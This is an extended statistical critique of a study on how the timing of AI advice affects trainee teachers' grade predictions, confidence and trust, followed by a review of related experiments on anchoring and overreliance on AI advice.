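Wang and colleagues describe the first two columns as main effects, which readers usually take to be averages over the other condition. In a model with an interaction, whether the estimates are averages depends on how the researchers coded the conditions. Under treatment coding, each estimate is the effect at the other condition's baseline. This coding is the default in R, the statistical software they used. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models (2018)* illustrates the difference with simulated data in which a factor has an effect of 0 in one condition and 20 in the other. Treatment coding gives a "main effect" of 0, with a p-value above 0.999. A conventional analysis of the same data tests the average effect of 10 and gives a p-value of 0.04.

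The row labels "Sequential" and "Inconsistency" in the paper's results suggest treatment coding with concurrent presentation and agreement as the baselines, although the paper doesn't state this. If so, the −0.04 for error compares the two presentations only for pupils on whom the person and the AI agreed. For the other pupils, the estimated difference is −0.04 − 0.20 = −0.24, meaning lower error with sequential presentation. Disagreement raised error by 0.26 in the concurrent group but only by 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 in the sequential group. The corresponding gaps in the raw averages, 0.19 and 0.02 points, fit this reading. Sequential presentation may therefore have helped when the person and the AI disagreed, but the study doesn't establish this because the paper gives no interval for the combined figures.

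On the same reading, disagreement would have lowered the concurrent group's confidence by 0.33 on the hidden scale, yet the group's average ratings were practically the same with and without it (5.94 and 5.93). The model's random intercepts could explain this. Suppose one participant agrees with the AI on 5 pupils, with average confidence of 6.6, and disagrees on 20, with an average of 6.0. Another agrees on 20, with an average of 5.6, and disagrees on 5, with an average of 5.0. Both are 0.6 points less confident when they disagree, but the pooled average is 5.8 for both agreement and disagreement because the more confident person supplied most of the disagreements. The model would still detect the drop because it compares each person's ratings with that person's other ratings. Checking whether this happened in the study would require knowing how often each participant agreed with the AI.

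### What the design cannot separate

Wang and colleagues call consistency a within-subjects factor, which normally means something experimenters vary for each participant, but here it depended on the participants' own answers. A pupil whose grades fell sharply between the two terms is harder to predict, and this difficulty could produce a disagreement, a larger error and a less confident teacher without any of these causing the others. The random intercepts for rounds would account for hard-to-predict pupils only if everyone saw the same pupils in the same order, which the paper doesn't specify.

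Even the randomised comparison becomes less reliable once the trials are divided by agreement, because presentation may itself affect how often people agree with the AI. If it does, the trials where people agreed with the AI involve different kinds of pupils in the two groups, and any difference between the groups on those trials is partly due to the pupils.

The paper doesn't specify whether consistency in the sequential group refers to the initial judgement or the final decision, so that group's nearly equal errors (0.80 and 0.82) are open to two interpretations. If it refers to the initial judgement, participants who disagreed with the AI at first may have corrected their mistakes by moving towards its answer. If it refers to the final decision, people whose final decisions differed from the AI's advice did about as well as those whose decisions matched it.

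It is also unclear how close the participant's and the AI's predictions had to be to count as agreement. A random forest's prediction is an average, so it might be 10.4, while the whole-number errors suggest that participants entered whole grades. The researchers must have rounded the AI's prediction or allowed a margin. A wider margin would reclassify some disagreements, which would change every comparison between agreements and disagreements.

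The study had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the AI improved anyone's predictions. It also can't show overreliance, because it doesn't report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. When participants in the concurrent group disagreed with the AI, their error was 0.99. Departing from the advice helped them if the AI's own average error for those pupils was higher than that, and hurt them if it was lower. Wang and colleagues had the AI's predictions and the actual grades, so they could have calculated the AI's error, but they report only the participants' errors.

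## Does presentation affect performance through confidence and trust?

The cumulative link model showed no clear effect of presentation on error. Wang and colleagues then fitted a path model to test whether presentation affects error indirectly, by changing people's confidence and, in turn, their trust in the AI. They concluded that sequential presentation lowers confidence and so harms performance when people often disagree with the AI. However, adding up all the paths in their model gives the opposite result, and the study's design can't show that confidence or trust caused the errors.

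### Mediation and moderation

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose sequential presentation lowers the teacher's confidence by one point on the rating scale, so she looks at the term grades again, and each point of lost confidence reduces her error by 0.2 grade points. Confidence then mediates the effect of presentation on error. The effect through the mediator is called the indirect effect. In a simple linear model, it is the product of its steps, here −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 grade points. Any effect that doesn't pass through the mediator is the direct effect, and the two add up to the total effect.

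In serial mediation, an effect passes through two or more mediators in a row. Suppose each point of lost confidence also lowers the teacher's trust in the AI by 0.5 points, and each point of lost trust makes her ignore enough good advice to raise her error by 0.2 points. The serial route from presentation to confidence to trust to error then adds 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points to her error. The other route lowers her error by 0.2 points, so sequential presentation reduces it by 0.1 points overall. *How do core personality traits influence short video dependence*, which describes a serial model from another field, uses the term inconsistent mediation for indirect effects with opposite signs. Such effects can cancel out, so Wang and colleagues had good reason to look for indirect routes even though they had found no clear overall effect.

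Moderation means that the size of an effect depends on another variable. If sequential presentation lowers confidence by two points for teachers who rarely agree with the AI and does not change it for teachers who usually agree, agreement moderates the effect of presentation on confidence. The serial route passes through confidence, so it adds 0.2 to the first group's error and nothing to the second's. Mediation whose size depends on another variable in this way is called moderated mediation.

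### The path model

Wang and colleagues' model has an arrow from presentation to each of confidence, trust and error. Confidence also has arrows to trust and error, and trust has one to error. The moderator is the share of a participant's decisions that were consistent with the AI's, and it acts only on confidence. Leaving out the constants, the published estimates amount to three equations:

confidence = −0.613*S* − 0.440*C* + 0.791*SC*

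trust = 0.399*S* + 0.686 × confidence

error = −0.223*S* + 0.562 × confidence − 0.599 × trust

Here *S* is 1 for sequential presentation and 0 for concurrent, and *C* is the number of standard deviations by which a participant's share of consistent decisions is above or below the average. Confidence, trust and error are also in standard deviations. The paper doesn't state this coding, but its figures fit it. With groups of 29 and 30 people, the difference between the group averages should have a standard error of about 0.26 standard deviations, and the published standard error for the effect on confidence is 0.253. The match also suggests that the researchers averaged each participant's 25 trials before fitting the model.

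Wang and colleagues base their main conclusion on the serial route, which runs from presentation through confidence and then trust to error. Among participants whose share of consistent decisions was one standard deviation below average, estimated confidence was 1.405 standard deviations lower with sequential presentation. The gap was 0.613 at average consistency. At one standard deviation above average, estimated confidence was 0.178 higher with sequential presentation, which is not clearly different from zero. Less confident participants also trusted the AI less, and those who trusted it less made larger errors. Multiplying the estimates for these steps gives an increase in error of 0.577 with sequential presentation at low consistency (p = .021), but no clear effect at high consistency (−0.073, p = .602).

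This is a plausible account of how people might react. A teacher who sees the AI's 10 while she is still reading the pupil's record may settle on a grade without noticing any conflict. If she has already entered 12 when she sees the 10, she will notice it. If this happens with many pupils, she may start to doubt herself. She may also decide that the AI is no good and ignore advice that would have helped. If the AI usually agrees with her, entering her grade first does her no harm. Averaging over teachers who often disagree with the AI and teachers who usually agree with it could easily hide the effect.

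The evidence for moderation is also stronger in the path model, where the interaction is 0.791 (95% interval 0.318 to 1.201), than in the cumulative link model, where the interaction for confidence was inconclusive. The path model is based on how often a participant agreed with the AI over the whole task, while the cumulative link model is based on whether they agreed about a particular pupil. Wang and colleagues recommend matching AI systems to their users' abilities, so that the two don't disagree too often, and giving timely, understandable feedback when they disagree.

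### Adding up the routes

The increase of 0.577 is the effect along only one of the four routes from presentation to error. The table shows the product of the published coefficients along each route, for participants with low, average and high consistency. Negative numbers mean smaller errors with sequential presentation.

| Route from presentation to error | Low consistency | Average | High consistency |
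|---|---|---|---|
| Through confidence, then trust | +0.577 | +0.252 | −0.073 |
| Through confidence alone | −0.790 | −0.345 | +0.100 |
| Through trust alone | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.239 |
| All indirect routes | −0.452 | −0.332 | −0.212 |
| Direct | −0.223 | −0.223 | −0.223 |
| Total | −0.675 | −0.555 | −0.435 |

The two routes through confidence affect error in opposite directions. Lower confidence goes with lower trust, which goes with larger errors. But among people with the same trust, lower confidence goes with smaller errors, and this link is stronger than the route through trust. A drop of one standard deviation in confidence therefore reduces the predicted error by 0.562 − (0.686 × 0.599) = 0.151. At low consistency, where sequential presentation lowers confidence most, the two routes together reduce error by about 0.21.

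Wang and colleagues report that more confident participants made larger errors at a given level of trust. But in their discussion they treat the loss of confidence as harmful, because they consider only the route through trust. When all four routes are included, the model predicts smaller errors with sequential presentation at every level of consistency. The predicted advantage is largest at low consistency, where they warn of harm.

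That doesn't establish that sequential presentation helps. The paper gives no interval for the totals, and the direct effect alone could plausibly lie between −0.641 and 0.185. The raw averages for cases of disagreement point the same way. The simplest test would be to compare the average errors of the two randomised groups, which needs no assumptions about confidence or trust and would show whether there was a total effect to explain.

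### Trust at equal confidence

Wang and colleagues also report that sequential presentation significantly increased trust (0.399, p = .049). In the cumulative link model, the estimate for trust was negative, although its interval included zero. The results differ because 0.399 is the effect among people who are equally confident. Sequential presentation also lowers confidence, which is associated with lower trust, so its total effect on trust at average consistency is close to zero (0.399 − 0.613 × 0.686 = −0.02).

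Even a difference in performance between people with equal confidence may not be caused by presentation. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains why with two calculus students, Alexa and Siri. An experiment randomly assigns Alexa's class, but not Siri's, to weekly quizzes, which make students study more. Students who love maths also study more, and they do other things that raise their grades. If Alexa and Siri both studied for 28 hours, Siri is likely to do better in the exam, because she studied that long without quizzes and so probably loves maths more. Among students who studied equally long, quizzes therefore seem to lower grades, although they may do no harm.

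Something similar can happen with ratings. Suppose two participants, one from each group, both report an average confidence of 5.5. Since sequential presentation tends to lower confidence, the participant in that group would probably have given higher ratings without it. People who give high ratings for confidence may well give high ratings for trust too, particularly when they answer the two questions one after the other. The participant in the sequential group would then report more trust than the other participant even if presentation had no effect on trust.

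If presentation had no effect on trust, and such rating habits produced the whole link of 0.686 between confidence and trust, the coefficient for presentation at equal confidence would be 0.613 × 0.686 = 0.42, almost the same as the published 0.399. This doesn't prove that rating habits are the explanation, but the data provide little evidence that sequential presentation builds trust. The route through trust alone (−0.239) and the serial route (+0.252) nearly cancel at average consistency because their sum is the effect of presentation on trust multiplied by the link from trust to error, and the effect of presentation on trust is close to zero.

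### Consistency and confidence

If the groups are coded 0 and 1, the coefficient of −0.440 for consistency applies to the concurrent group, where participants who agreed with the AI more often were less confident. In the sequential group the coefficient would be −0.440 + 0.791 = +0.351, meaning that participants who agreed more often were more confident.

The path model compares different people rather than one person's ratings of different pupils, so its result for the concurrent group can be true even though the cumulative link model showed that people were less confident when they disagreed with the AI. The result also fits the suggestion that most of the concurrent group's disagreements came from its more confident participants, which would explain the group's nearly equal averages.

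One possible reason the two groups differed is that unsure participants in the concurrent group copied the number on the screen, while confident ones entered their own. Participants in the sequential group had to answer before seeing the advice, so a match may have felt like confirmation. Another possibility is that the more skilled participants in the sequential group were both more confident and more likely to reach the AI's answer on their own. These are guesses, and the published data aren't enough to distinguish between them. Separate counts of initial matches and of switches to the AI's answer would help, at least for the sequential group.

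If the guess about copying is right, low confidence caused agreement in the concurrent group, whereas the path model assumes that agreement affects confidence. Consistency would also be a questionable moderator, because a moderator must not depend on the treatment, and presentation may influence how often people agree with the AI, or which people do. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that conditioning on a variable affected by the treatment can bias estimates of the treatment's effect.

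Researchers showed 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A random half of the biographies added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee for the US Supreme Court. The added sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to Eid politically, using a rating of her views collected after the biography. The sentence seemed to raise support by 0.257 points among those who felt close to her and lower it by 0.460 points among the others.

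The positive effect was spurious. The sentence about Trump made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it. Splitting people by how close they felt to her therefore undid the random assignment, because the groups being compared contained different kinds of people. This mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental papers in three leading political science journals adjusted for, or selected on, variables that the treatment could have affected.

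The same thing could have happened with the trainee teachers. In the concurrent group, participants with low consistency often departed from a number they could already see, which may take confidence. In the sequential group, some participants with low consistency may have been poor at predicting grades and unsure of themselves. The gap of −1.405 could reflect this difference between participants more than any effect of presentation. Equal average consistency in the two groups wouldn't remove the problem, because different kinds of people could still have scored low in each.

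### Did confidence and trust cause the errors?

Participants rated their confidence and trust after entering their final decision for each pupil, when the error was already fixed, so the ratings themselves can't have caused it. The model could still hold if the ratings reflect feelings that people already had while deciding, or if doubts about one pupil carried over to the next. Wang and colleagues could have tested the second possibility by checking whether the ratings for one pupil predicted the error for the following pupil. Averages over all 25 trials mix ratings made before each decision with ratings made after it.

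The researchers also did not randomise confidence or trust, so other differences between people could explain why these ratings went with errors. Consistency is an obvious candidate. In the cumulative link model, disagreement went with much lower trust and, at least in the concurrent group, larger errors, yet the path model has no arrow from consistency to trust or error. If the AI was fairly accurate, a participant whose predictions were often far from the AI's would tend to make large errors and would probably report little trust. Trust and error would then be linked even if trust had no influence on anybody's decisions. Adding consistency to the equations for trust and error would show how much of the coefficient of −0.599 remained, though presentation may have affected consistency too.

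The chain also leaves out reliance. Trust can reduce error only by leading people to follow advice that is better than their own answers. The model doesn't include the participants' switches or the AI's errors, so it can't show whether people with low trust rejected good advice.

The order of the mediators is uncertain too. Losing confidence might lower trust, but a teacher who sees the AI make predictions she finds absurd might lose trust first and then feel less sure of decisions she made with its help. Without the moderator, a model in which trust affects confidence would fit the data equally well.

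Randomising presentation does not solve these problems. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) defines an indirect effect as the difference between two outcomes. For the teacher, the first is her error when presentation is sequential and she has the confidence that results from it. The second is her error when presentation is still sequential but she has the confidence she would have had with concurrent presentation. The second error can't be observed because no participant is ever in that situation.

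Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming that, among people with the same presentation and the same recorded background, differences in confidence are as good as random. Imai and colleagues showed that without this assumption, when the mediator and the outcome each have only two values, an experiment can't establish even whether the average indirect effect is positive or negative, because the range of possible values always includes zero. Wang and colleagues need similar assumptions for both confidence and trust.

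### Intervals and p-values

The statistical evidence for the separate routes is mixed even if all the arrows are right. At average consistency, the p-values are .062 for the route through confidence alone, .086 for trust alone and .081 for the serial route. Wang and colleagues call these effects marginally significant. Yet all three 95% intervals exclude zero, which is the rule the authors used for the cumulative link model:

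- Confidence alone: −0.822 to −0.059.
- Trust alone: −0.559 to −0.011.
- Confidence, then trust: 0.046 to 0.653.

The intervals come from bootstrapping. The software draws a new sample from the original participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits the model again. It repeats this 5,000 times and uses the spread of the estimates to form an interval. The paper doesn't explain how the p-values were calculated, but they are consistent with simply dividing each estimate by its standard deviation. For the serial route, 0.252/0.145 = 1.74, which gives a p-value of about .08 if the estimates follow a normal distribution.

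Products of uncertain estimates usually have a lopsided distribution, so the two methods can disagree. *Comparing Indirect Effects in Different Groups* notes that methods based on the normal distribution perform poorly for indirect effects and that earlier studies recommend bootstrapping. By that standard, the evidence for the three routes is somewhat stronger than "marginally significant" suggests. Blake (2010), in *Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, faced the same conflict in another program, Mplus. He asked on its forum which result to believe, and the person who replied left the choice to him.

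The p-value and interval also conflict for the effect of sequential presentation on trust, this time with a p-value of .049 and an interval that includes zero (−0.014 to 0.790). The paper calls this effect significant, although it would fail the test the paper applied to its earlier results. The paper also gives two intervals for the same serial effect at average consistency, 0.046 to 0.653 in one table and 0.018 to 0.579 in another. Two different methods of forming a bootstrap interval could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't mention any.

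Wang and colleagues tested a chain of three steps with 59 people, a small sample for such a complex model. According to simulations cited in *A Moderated Mediation Model of Maternal Perinatal Stress*, a study needs 71 people for an 80% chance of detecting a simple indirect effect with two medium-sized steps. *The interplay between perceived stress, psychological flexibility, and interpretation biases* cites a minimum of 200 for detecting medium effects in moderated mediation. Some of the steps Wang and colleagues estimated are large, which makes them easier to detect, but small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate effect sizes. A larger sample would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't remove any bias from the way the study measured its mediators.

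### An experiment to test the chain

To test whether presentation affects performance through confidence and trust, researchers would have to change confidence and trust as well as presentation. Imai and colleagues describe a parallel design, which randomly assigns each person to one of two experiments. The first varies only presentation and records the outcome and the mediator, such as confidence. The second varies presentation and the mediator independently. Together, they show how much presentation changes confidence and how error changes when researchers alter confidence by other means.

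Researchers can't set a teacher's confidence directly, but they can encourage it to rise or fall, which Imai and colleagues call a parallel encouragement design. Before the main task, some participants could practise on pupils whose grades are easy to predict and others on pupils whose grades are hard to predict, with feedback on their predictions. The design supports conclusions only about people whose confidence responds to the practice. It also requires that the practice affect error only through confidence, but hard examples might also make people more careful or teach them more about grades. A second random assignment could vary trust by showing the AI doing well in some participants' practice cases and badly in others'.

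*Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments can't overcome certain threats to conclusions about mediators. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes implicit-mediation analysis. As Simonsohn summarises it, researchers test several treatments that should change the mediator by different amounts. In the teacher's case, the sequential screen might show the AI's 10 with no comment, highlight the two-point gap, or add that experienced teachers often differ from the AI by that much. If presentation affects error through confidence, the versions that change confidence most should also change error most.

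Researchers should also randomly assign how often the AI agrees with participants. They could ask a separate group of trainee teachers to predict grades without advice, then use those predictions to pick two sets of pupils, one where the AI's prediction is usually close to the trainees' and one where it usually isn't. The AI's average error should be the same in both sets, so that frequent disagreement doesn't also mean worse advice. Each participant would be randomly assigned one set and one presentation, and would rate confidence and trust before entering each final decision. Recording initial judgements in the sequential group would show whether participants who lost trust then rejected advice that was better than their own answers.

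## Does it matter whether advice comes before or after a person's own judgement?

Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of presentation on trainee teachers' errors, but with 59 people they could easily have missed one. Other researchers have compared concurrent and sequential presentation directly, with conflicting results. In some experiments, judging first made people slightly more accurate or less likely to accept wrong advice. In one published in March 2026, judging first made people accept wrong advice more often.

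### Why the order might matter

One reason for people to make their own judgement before seeing advice is to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. A teacher who sees the AI's grade of 10 before thinking about the pupil may settle on 10 or 11, even if she would have chosen 12 from the pupil's record alone. If she enters her own grade first, the AI's number can't influence that grade. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that independent reflection may also bring to mind relevant information she would otherwise have missed.

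But her own 12 can become an anchor too. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) collects several reasons why people may not change a decision they have reached. They have already spent effort on it, they give more weight to evidence that supports it, and reopening a finished case takes more work. People also tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

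Judging first may also make people more open to advice. A teacher who has struggled with a pupil's record knows how uncertain her own judgement is and may welcome a second opinion.

The switch rate helps to compare these predictions. Suppose the teacher's own answer would match the AI's for a share *m* of pupils. With sequential presentation, she switches to the AI's answer for a share *s* of the others, so her final agreement is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*. With concurrent presentation, she may also switch from the answer she would have reached alone. Tejeda and colleagues estimated this hidden switch rate, α, which makes her final agreement *m* + (1 − *m*)α. If seeing the advice first anchors her to it, or if she clings to an answer she has already entered, *s* will be lower than α and sequential presentation will reduce agreement. If judging first makes her more open to the advice, *s* will be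 higher than α.

Lower agreement with the advice would not by itself mean better decisions. A teacher who switches less often, whether the advice is right or wrong, will follow wrong advice less often but also reject correct advice more often.

### Small gains in accuracy

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports experiments on two tasks. In one, 1,156 people estimated the risk that a criminal defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 people estimated the risk that a borrower would default on a loan. Each person made 40 predictions, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of six conditions. These included no advice, advice from an algorithm shown alongside the case (concurrent), and the same advice shown after the person had made a first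 prediction (sequential). The algorithm was trained on past cases.

The score for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of default for a borrower who repays the loan scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. People who made predictions about defendants without advice averaged 0.75, the same score as always answering 50%.

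| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Concurrent advice | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Sequential advice, initial judgement | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Sequential advice, final decision | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Final decisions were slightly better when people saw the advice after making their own judgement (sequential advice) than when they saw it from the start (concurrent advice). The difference was 0.008 for defendants (p = .041) and 0.011 for loans (p = .019). These differences are small, but there was little room for improvement. For defendants, concurrent advice closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, and sequential advice closed 60%. For loans, concurrent advice closed 68% of the gap and sequential advice closed 82%.

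However, the sequential group had most of its advantage over unaided people before seeing the advice on each case. For defendants, initial judgements accounted for 0.022 of the total gain of 0.032. These judgements improved over the 40 cases, and for loans they improved sharply after the first case. Green and Chen conclude that people had learned from the algorithm's earlier predictions to make better ones themselves. A teacher who enters a grade and then sees the AI's could similarly learn how much weight the AI gives to the term grades. The concurrent group may have learned too, but it recorded no initial judgements to show this. The experiment therefore supports sequential presentation but doesn't show that it works by preventing anchoring.

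Judging first did not help people tell the algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones. In both tasks, the sequential group relied on the algorithm no more when its prediction was more accurate. Judging first did reduce one kind of bias. Relative to the algorithm's predictions, people with concurrent advice rated Black defendants as riskier than white defendants by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for people with sequential advice.

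In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, online participants also judged defendants' risk of re-arrest. Accuracy did not clearly differ between people who saw the algorithm's advice first and people who made their own judgement first. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, people who judged first had lower reliance loss, meaning that how much they relied on the algorithm was closer to the ideal. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so judging first did not help them recognise when the algorithm was the better judge.

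### Less overreliance, and less use of good advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, treat judging first as an example of cognitive forcing. The term comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. They suspected that people rarely examine each AI suggestion, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. Making people think about the case first might break this habit.

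In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Two designs showed its advice and an explanation together. Three others used cognitive forcing, where people either answered first and could then revise, pressed a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it.

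When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the concurrent designs and 48% with the cognitive forcing designs (p = .003). They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the concurrent designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People without any AI were right about the same meals 49% of the time, so wrong advice made people much less accurate even with cognitive forcing.

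Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time with the concurrent designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67% under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing protected people from some bad advice, but they also seem to have missed out on about as much good advice.

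The experiment is weaker evidence about judging first than about cognitive forcing in general, because these figures pool all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three but don't report results for each one. The button for requesting the suggestion may have produced much of the effect, since people who didn't press it couldn't follow a suggestion they hadn't seen. The reduction in overreliance was clear only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, whose overreliance fell from 77% to 57%.

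Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists each examine 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a probability for each finding and displayed a red flag if the probability was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight completed all 33 answers for an image, then pressed a button to see the AI's output.

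Radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's for 91% of findings in the concurrent group and 89% in the sequential group. The red flags provide better evidence of anchoring. A finding the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. At this threshold, the share of findings that radiologists marked as present jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and 11 in the sequential group. The sequential group hardly changed any answers after seeing the flags, so most of its jump probably came from the images or from how the researchers fitted the curve. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flag's effect than the 24-point jump. This difference came mostly from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health.

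The sequential group also rarely changed its answers, revising only 70 of 10,560. Fogliato and colleagues put this at about 5% of the cases where the initial judgement differed from the AI's. If the concurrent group, without seeing the advice, would have matched the AI as often as the sequential group initially did, the figures for final agreement imply that the advice changed roughly 20% of the judgements that would otherwise have differed from the AI's. With 19 radiologists and rounded percentages, that estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the advice had much less influence once people had committed to an answer.

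Radiologists are least likely to disagree about certain findings, which makes the correct answers for those findings the most reliable. On these findings, when the AI was right, the concurrent group was right 96% of the time and the sequential group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the concurrent group was right 62% of the time and the sequential group 66%. People who judged first again accepted less of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

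Overall accuracy in this experiment was 91% with concurrent advice and 90% when people judged first, although Spillner and colleagues cite it as one in which judging first improved performance. The experiment was too small to establish a difference in either direction. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who marked every finding absent would have been 93% accurate, better than either group.

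### More overreliance after judging first

In the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and saw each student's grades, exam results, family background and tuition payments. The researchers randomly assigned 152 people to concurrent presentation and 146 to sequential presentation. About half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

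Real models could predict these outcomes with more than 95% accuracy, so anyone with access to one could have just followed it. The researchers therefore simulated a weaker AI that was wrong about four of the 15 students, chosen at random. Its accuracy was slightly above the 70% that people had achieved in a pilot study. Participants did not learn how many of their answers were right until the end.

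Sequential presentation increased the acceptance of wrong advice (β = 0.46, p = .001), with and without explanations. The coefficient comes from a logistic model, so sequential presentation multiplied the odds of acceptance by e^0.46, or about 1.6. A person who accepts half of the wrong advice when it is presented concurrently would accept about 61% of it when it is presented sequentially.

The effect on agreement across all 15 students, including the four the AI was wrong about, was smaller and less certain (β = 0.18, p = .06). If 0.18 is roughly an average over the 15, the effect for the 11 students the AI was right about must have been below 0.1, so most of the additional agreement was with wrong advice.

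The researchers suggest that people who had already taken time over their first answer were more open to being swayed by the AI. The sequential group did switch in 35% of initial disagreements, far more often than the radiologists did. But greater openness should also have led people to accept more correct advice, and there is little sign that it did. However, people who already agreed with correct advice had no need to switch.

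Another explanation is possible because the measure of overreliance includes mistakes that people had already made alone. Perhaps people in the sequential group who first made the same mistake as the AI took its prediction as confirmation, while people in the concurrent group examined the prediction more critically. If the sequential group was instead more easily swayed, it should have switched often from right to wrong answers on the four students. The researchers have the initial judgements needed to check this, but they report only one switch rate for all disagreements.

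The mistakes about those four students are a small sample of possible mistakes. The statistical model included differences in how hard each student was to predict, but not differences in how much presentation mattered for each. One student with a misleading record could have produced much of the result. The low p-value is good evidence that presentation mattered for these four students, but weaker evidence that it would have the same effect with other mistakes.

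The paper gives final accuracy only for all participants together (73%, against 67% for the sequential group before advice), so it is unclear how much the extra overreliance reduced accuracy. The task had only two possible answers, so accepting wrong advice always meant being wrong. The rise in acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 61%, on four of the 15 students, would lower accuracy by about three percentage points, unless gains on the other 11 offset the loss.

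### Could differences between the experiments explain the conflict?

| Experiment | Task and participants | AI compared with people | Feedback after each case | Measure of reliance | Result of judging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Risk of defendants and borrowers; 1,888 online participations | Better: 0.803 v 0.750 and 0.823 v 0.757 | None in the conditions compared | Influence of the advice; exact matches | Slightly better scores |
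| Buçinca and colleagues | Ingredients in meals; 199 online participants | Much better: 75% v 42% | None described | Final agreement with wrong advice | Less overreliance, same accuracy (three forcing designs pooled) |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Dog X-rays; 19 veterinary radiologists | Better: 94% v 90–91% with advice | None described | Final agreement; jump at the flag; revisions | Less agreement with right and wrong advice, similar accuracy |
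| Spillner and colleagues | Student dropout; 298 online participants | Slightly better: 73% v 67% | None | Final agreement, including with wrong advice; switch rate | More overreliance; effect on accuracy not reported |

Feedback probably doesn't account for the conflict, because none of the papers describes telling the groups compared here whether each answer was right. Showing explanations with the advice doesn't account for it either. Buçinca and colleagues used explanations in every design with advice, but Spillner and colleagues found that people overrelied more after judging first, whether or not they saw an explanation.

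Whether agreeing with the AI more often improves accuracy depends partly on how much more accurate the AI is than the people using it. In Green and Chen's experiments, the conditions in which people matched the algorithm more often also had better scores, as expected when the algorithm predicts better than people do. The student-support participants were nearly as accurate as the AI, so they had less to gain from following it more often. This could explain why accuracy rose in one experiment while overreliance rose in another. It doesn't explain why judging first made people more likely to accept wrong advice about students but less likely to accept it about X-rays.

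The effort of changing an answer is a more plausible explanation for that. The radiologists had to return to a form with 33 completed answers, while the student-support participants had to reconsider a single choice. The radiologists were also experts who may have had good reason to prefer their own judgement. The experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences, but self-rated knowledge of the subject didn't significantly change the effect of presentation on overreliance among the student-support participants. This is some evidence against expertise as the explanation, although self-rated knowledge of university life is very different from years of professional practice.

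The kind of error may matter too. Judging first may protect people mainly from errors they can see once they have looked at the case for themselves. In the meal task, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Someone who had already picked out the rice would notice it was missing. In the student task, the AI gave the wrong prediction, and people who were right only two-thirds of the time on their own often had no firm basis for rejecting it.

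Low effort doesn't explain the student-support result. Spillner and colleagues point out that participants who didn't care would probably have copied the AI when its advice appeared with the task, and kept their first answer when the advice came afterwards. Overreliance would then have been lower when participants judged first, but it was higher.

Buçinca and colleagues' result may not contradict the later finding about judging first, because it could have come mainly from the button and the delay. Differences in average accuracy have also been small in every direct comparison, and a trial that gave clinicians AI advice before or after their own judgement found no significant overall difference. Researchers could test the remaining explanations for the conflict by varying presentation, how visible the AI's errors are, and how much work it takes to revise an answer. They would need to include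 many different AI errors and to report switches from right to wrong answers separately from switches from wrong to right.

### Effects on reported trust and confidence

In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the timing of advice had no overall effect on reported trust, but its effect depended on whether the advice came with an explanation (p < .01 for the interaction). With explanations, trust on a five-point scale averaged 3.34 when participants judged first and 3.09 when they saw the advice alongside the student's record. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. People who have already studied a record may find an explanation more convincing because they recognise the facts it highlights. Participants who felt they knew the subject also reported more trust when they judged first, while those who felt they didn't reported more when they saw the advice alongside the record.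 Overreliance was higher when participants judged first, regardless of explanations or how well they felt they knew the subject.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, trust was slightly lower with the forcing designs (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5), but the difference could be due to chance. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, trust was significantly lower with these designs (3.56 against 3.89). This was also the group whose overreliance clearly fell.

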